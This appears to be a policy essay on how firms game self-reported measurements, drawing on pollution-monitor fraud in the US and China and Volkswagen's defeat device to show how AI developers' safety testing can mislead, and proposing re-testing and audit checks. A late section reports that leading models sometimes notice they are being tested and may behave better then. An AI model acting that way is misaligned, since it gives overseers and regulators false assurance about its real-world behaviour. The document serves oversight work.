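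EPA officials gave the researchers a more innocent explanation, that local agencies might take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a polluted spell. Mu and colleagues replied that, if so, the maintenance had made the monitors miss the pollution. The data can't show what anyone intended, but the EPA can correct the record without proving intent, because a monitor that isn't running on the worst days makes the air look cleaner than it is, whatever the reason.

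### What happened when China automated its monitors

Chinese city officials had an even stronger motive, because their promotion depended partly on meeting environmental targets and they reported their own pollution data. From about 2012 the central government connected pollution monitors to a system that sent readings to Beijing in real time.

*Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared readings from just before and after the change at 654 stations in 123 cities. Reported levels of PM10, a standard measure of particle pollution, jumped by 35 micrograms per cubic meter. The average afterwards was 99.5, so the old reports had apparently left out about a third of the pollution. Satellite readings showed no such jump, and the equipment measuring PM10 had not changed.

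Greenstone and colleagues also made separate estimates for 74 cities and found statistically significant under-reporting in 33. Many of the others may have reported honestly, although a small distortion would be hard to detect in a single city. Garnache, Ghosh and Gibney (2024), in *Replication*, reproduced the main result and found that it held with different weather data and statistical methods.

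Automation didn't end the gaming. Local officials sprayed water near sensors to lower the readings, and in Xi'an some stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. So in 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms that it selected and paid directly. The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat had shown that a similar arrangement could work.

Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026), in *Strategic Capture of Monitors*, found that cities then began giving other contracts to the firms that monitored them. The probability that a city had done so rose by 16.6 percentage points, from 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted. According to the paper's slides, reported fine-particle pollution fell by 6% after such contracts, while satellite readings did not change. Cities also took less action against polluters close to the stations.

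Fisman and colleagues roughly estimate that, in cities with these contracts, collusion canceled at least 65% of any improvement from the reform. Selecting and paying assessors independently is therefore not enough if they can earn money from the same client in other ways. An AI law should bar assessors from selling consulting or software to the developers they assess, and from writing lenient reports in the hope of getting such work later.

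In both countries the likely cheats were local governments, because a bad reading would hurt them. Governments that use AI can have the same motive. A welfare agency that buys a system to detect fraud may not want to discover how many innocent people it accuses. Its records therefore need an outside check as much as a company's do.

### How Volkswagen passed its emissions tests

Volkswagen fitted its diesel cars with software that detected the official American emissions test. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's explanation that the software used the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. When these matched the test, the software turned the pollution controls fully on. In normal driving it made them less effective, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of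 nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs and help form smog.

The fraud came to light through a study meant to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could be clean, as those sold under America's stricter limits supposedly were. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired a small team at West Virginia University, which tested two Volkswagens and a BMW in the laboratory and on the road in spring 2013. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The BMW met the limit, which suggested that it was achievable.

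The team finished its report in May 2014. Volkswagen blamed a software problem and announced a voluntary recall that December. Its engineers admitted the cheating to California regulators on 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the report, according to a timeline from the university's emissions center, CAFEE (2019).

Official testing had found nothing wrong with Volkswagen's cars. Yacobucci (2015), in *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*, explains that manufacturers had to test cars after selling them and that the EPA tested a few dozen vehicles a year in its own laboratory. More tests of the same kind would also have found nothing, because Volkswagen's software was designed to pass them. Regulators had reason to be suspicious, since the EPA had accused Volkswagen in 1973 of using a similar device.

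The software was in about 590,000 cars sold in the United States. In January 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, and prosecutors indicted six executives and employees, according to the US Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*. The EPA had changed its methods much sooner, adding checks for such devices a week after it publicly accused the company, according to its *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

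### How many results to test again

Based on this history, an authority that relies on a firm's own measurements should compare them with something the firm doesn't control, such as a satellite reading or a drive on an ordinary road. It should vary when, where and how it checks, because a firm can prepare for a procedure it knows. If results are missing, it should use a cautious estimate unless the firm can show that the reason they are missing is unrelated to what they would likely have been. It should also repeat a random sample of the firm's tests.

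That sample can be small. Suppose AI developers file several hundred clean test results a year, 10% of which are false, and a second test always exposes a false one. Each re-test then has a 0.9 chance of finding nothing wrong. The chance that every re-test finds nothing is 5.2% for 28 re-tests (0.9^28) and 4.7% for 29, so the authority needs 29 to have a 95% chance of catching at least one false result. It would need about the same number if developers filed thousands of results.

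Rarer cheating takes more re-tests to catch. If 5% of the results are false, the authority needs 59 re-tests, and if 1% are false, it needs 299. It also needs 59 if 10% are false but re-testing exposes only half of them. If all 29 re-tests come back clean, the authority can conclude only that the rate of false results is probably below 10%.

Random re-testing is good at catching a developer that falsifies many results, but it can easily miss a single false one. If a developer files 50 results and falsifies only one, the authority would have to repeat 48 of the tests to have at least a 95% chance of finding it. The authority should therefore always repeat the few tests that matter most, such as those used to rule out that a model could help with biological weapons, and choose at random among the rest.

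AI models can also answer the same question differently each time, so an honestly reported result may not repeat exactly. The authority should decide in advance how large a difference counts as a failure. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model it tested, along with the instructions and tools used in the test.

### Which AI tests developers run

A developer decides which tests to run, how hard to probe the model, when to test and what to publish. Each decision can make a dangerous model look safe without anyone falsifying a number.

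*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used AI agents. The researchers found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. Developers had published safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four agents. Others may have tested the underlying model instead, or tested the agent and kept the results private. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

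The index records "None" if the researchers confirmed that something doesn't exist and "None found" if they couldn't find it. Regulators could require developers to make the same distinction. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a form on which a developer marks a model as resistant to a certain kind of attack, vulnerable to it, or not tested. Readers can't tell from a blank whether a test was run, but a developer that falsely denies having run one can be punished for the false statement. The form still makes numerical safety results optional, which is a large gap.

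A company may skip a test out of indifference rather than fear of the result. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) compared 186 reports that developers published when releasing models with 248 later sources, mostly by outsiders. Developers reported little about social effects, and their reporting on bias and environmental impact was declining. Interviews with developers suggested that they give such disclosures low priority unless customers ask for them or the law requires them. That is closer to indifference than to strategic ignorance, but a legal duty to test would help with both.

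### How hard developers push the model

To find out whether a model has a dangerous skill, testers have to draw it out with good instructions, suitable tools and repeated attempts, a process called elicitation. Careless elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is.

In 2025, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* criticized OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic for testing their models in ways that didn't bring out their full ability, and for not explaining why they thought their results showed that the models were safe. *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* gives examples. OpenAI's o3 model did well on one biology test and matched or beat human experts on three others. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of giving beginners meaningful help with known biological threats, but didn't explain what result would have shown that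 o3 could already do so. Anthropic concluded that Claude 3.7 Sonnet couldn't complete software tasks that take a person two to eight hours, although at least one of the tests seemed to understate its ability.

These are one critic's judgments about models that developers have since replaced. Both companies soon applied stronger biological safeguards to new systems as a precaution, which made the exact test results less important. But METR later raised the same underlying complaint when it criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report.

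A developer can also get a reassuring result by testing the model only with its safeguards on. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for fuller reporting of how developers run chemical and biological tests, warns that this makes a model appear less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed the safeguards. Developers can fairly answer that the public uses the protected version. A useful report would give both results, so readers could see how much depends on the safeguards.

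### Late documents and falling transparency scores

In March 2025 Google released an early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual safety document, which followed about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. In April OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a separate safety document because it didn't consider it a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its safety document in August. Google's and OpenAI's reasons are understandable, but people could use the models before outsiders could read about their risks.

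Such delays should be rarer now that California's SB 53 requires a risk summary at release. But a document published on time can still describe an earlier version of the model, because developers often keep training a model after testing begins. An authority should ask for the date of each test and the model version tested, and repeat the important tests on the version released to the public.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* gives a broader picture of what companies publish. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary from the research center behind the index, says the researchers changed the questions and made several harder. The drop therefore doesn't measure how much the companies' behavior changed.

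Other evidence suggests that some companies did become less open. The index scored nine companies in both 2024 and 2025. All nine prepared their own reports in 2024, but only seven did in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much computing power and energy it used for training, though it remained one of the most transparent companies overall.

No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. A model that has trained on the questions in a safety test may pass because it has memorized the right responses, then fail when a user words the request differently.

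Firms can also earn high transparency scores just by completing paperwork. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which describes a system for collecting published test results, warns that developers may present a high completeness score as proof of good testing, when it shows only that they filled in the documents. Outside evaluators also leave gaps in their reporting. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports omitted the evaluators' backgrounds, their conflicts of interest and how much access they had to the model.

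### Models that recognize a test

Volkswagen's engineers had to write software to recognize a test, but an AI model can learn to do this in training without anyone intending it. In 2025 and 2026, developers and outside evaluators reported that leading models sometimes write, while working on a task, that it looks like a test. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, a good result is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

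A model's remark that it is being tested doesn't by itself prove that it behaved differently, and a model can respond to signs of a test without mentioning them. Testers should report how often such remarks occur and whether results differ when they occur. They can also build tests from real tasks and compare the results with a sample of real use.

### Telling gaming from honest difficulty

Developers have good reasons for some of the gaps. A detailed account of a biological weapons test could help an attacker, and published questions may end up in the training data of later models. Thorough elicitation takes skilled people weeks, and a test that was hard last year may be so easy now that it can't distinguish between this year's models. Some dangers have no reliable test yet.

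The pollution studies suggest that an authority can tell these difficulties from gaming by checking whether the gaps occur where the firm benefits from them. A monitor that breaks down by accident should fail on clean days as well as dirty ones, and a developer that is short of time would probably cut corners on all its tests. Suppose a developer instead gives a model ten attempts and the best tools on a coding test it will advertise, but one attempt and no tools on a hacking test that could trigger expensive safeguards. Its staff evidently know how to get the best performance from a model, so the authority should ask why they didn't do so on the hacking test.

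Statistics will rarely settle the matter for AI, because there are only a few frontier developers, whereas Zou could compare more than a thousand monitoring sites. An authority will usually have to examine the records of individual tests instead. The checklist below lists signs that evidence may be missing because nobody looked, or because someone looked in the wrong place. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, so it comes with a way to investigate it.

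| Warning sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to ask for or do |
|---|---|---|
| A report has a blank where a result should be | The question doesn't apply to the product | A signed statement of "tested", "not tested" or "not applicable" |
| Measurements stop when trouble is likely | Equipment failed or staff were busy | The dates of all gaps, including those in quiet periods |
| Many results fall just on the safe side of a limit | The firm designs its products to meet the limit | Unannounced re-tests of the results closest to the limit |
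| The firm's figures improve but an outside measure doesn't | The two measure different things | The raw data and a direct comparison on the same cases |
| Every test follows a procedure the firm knows in advance | Standard tests make products easier to compare | An unfamiliar test under ordinary conditions |
| The firm tests harder for skills it advertises than for dangers | Tests for dangers need scarce specialists | The number of attempts, tools and staff hours for each test |
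| The firm tested a different version from the one it released | Later changes were minor | A list of the changes and a re-test of the released version |
| The firm stops measuring something it used to measure | The old test no longer gives useful results | The last results, the reason for stopping and the name of whoever decided |
| Outsiders receive complaints that don't appear in the firm's records | Users didn't know how to contact the firm | A random sample of messages to customer support |
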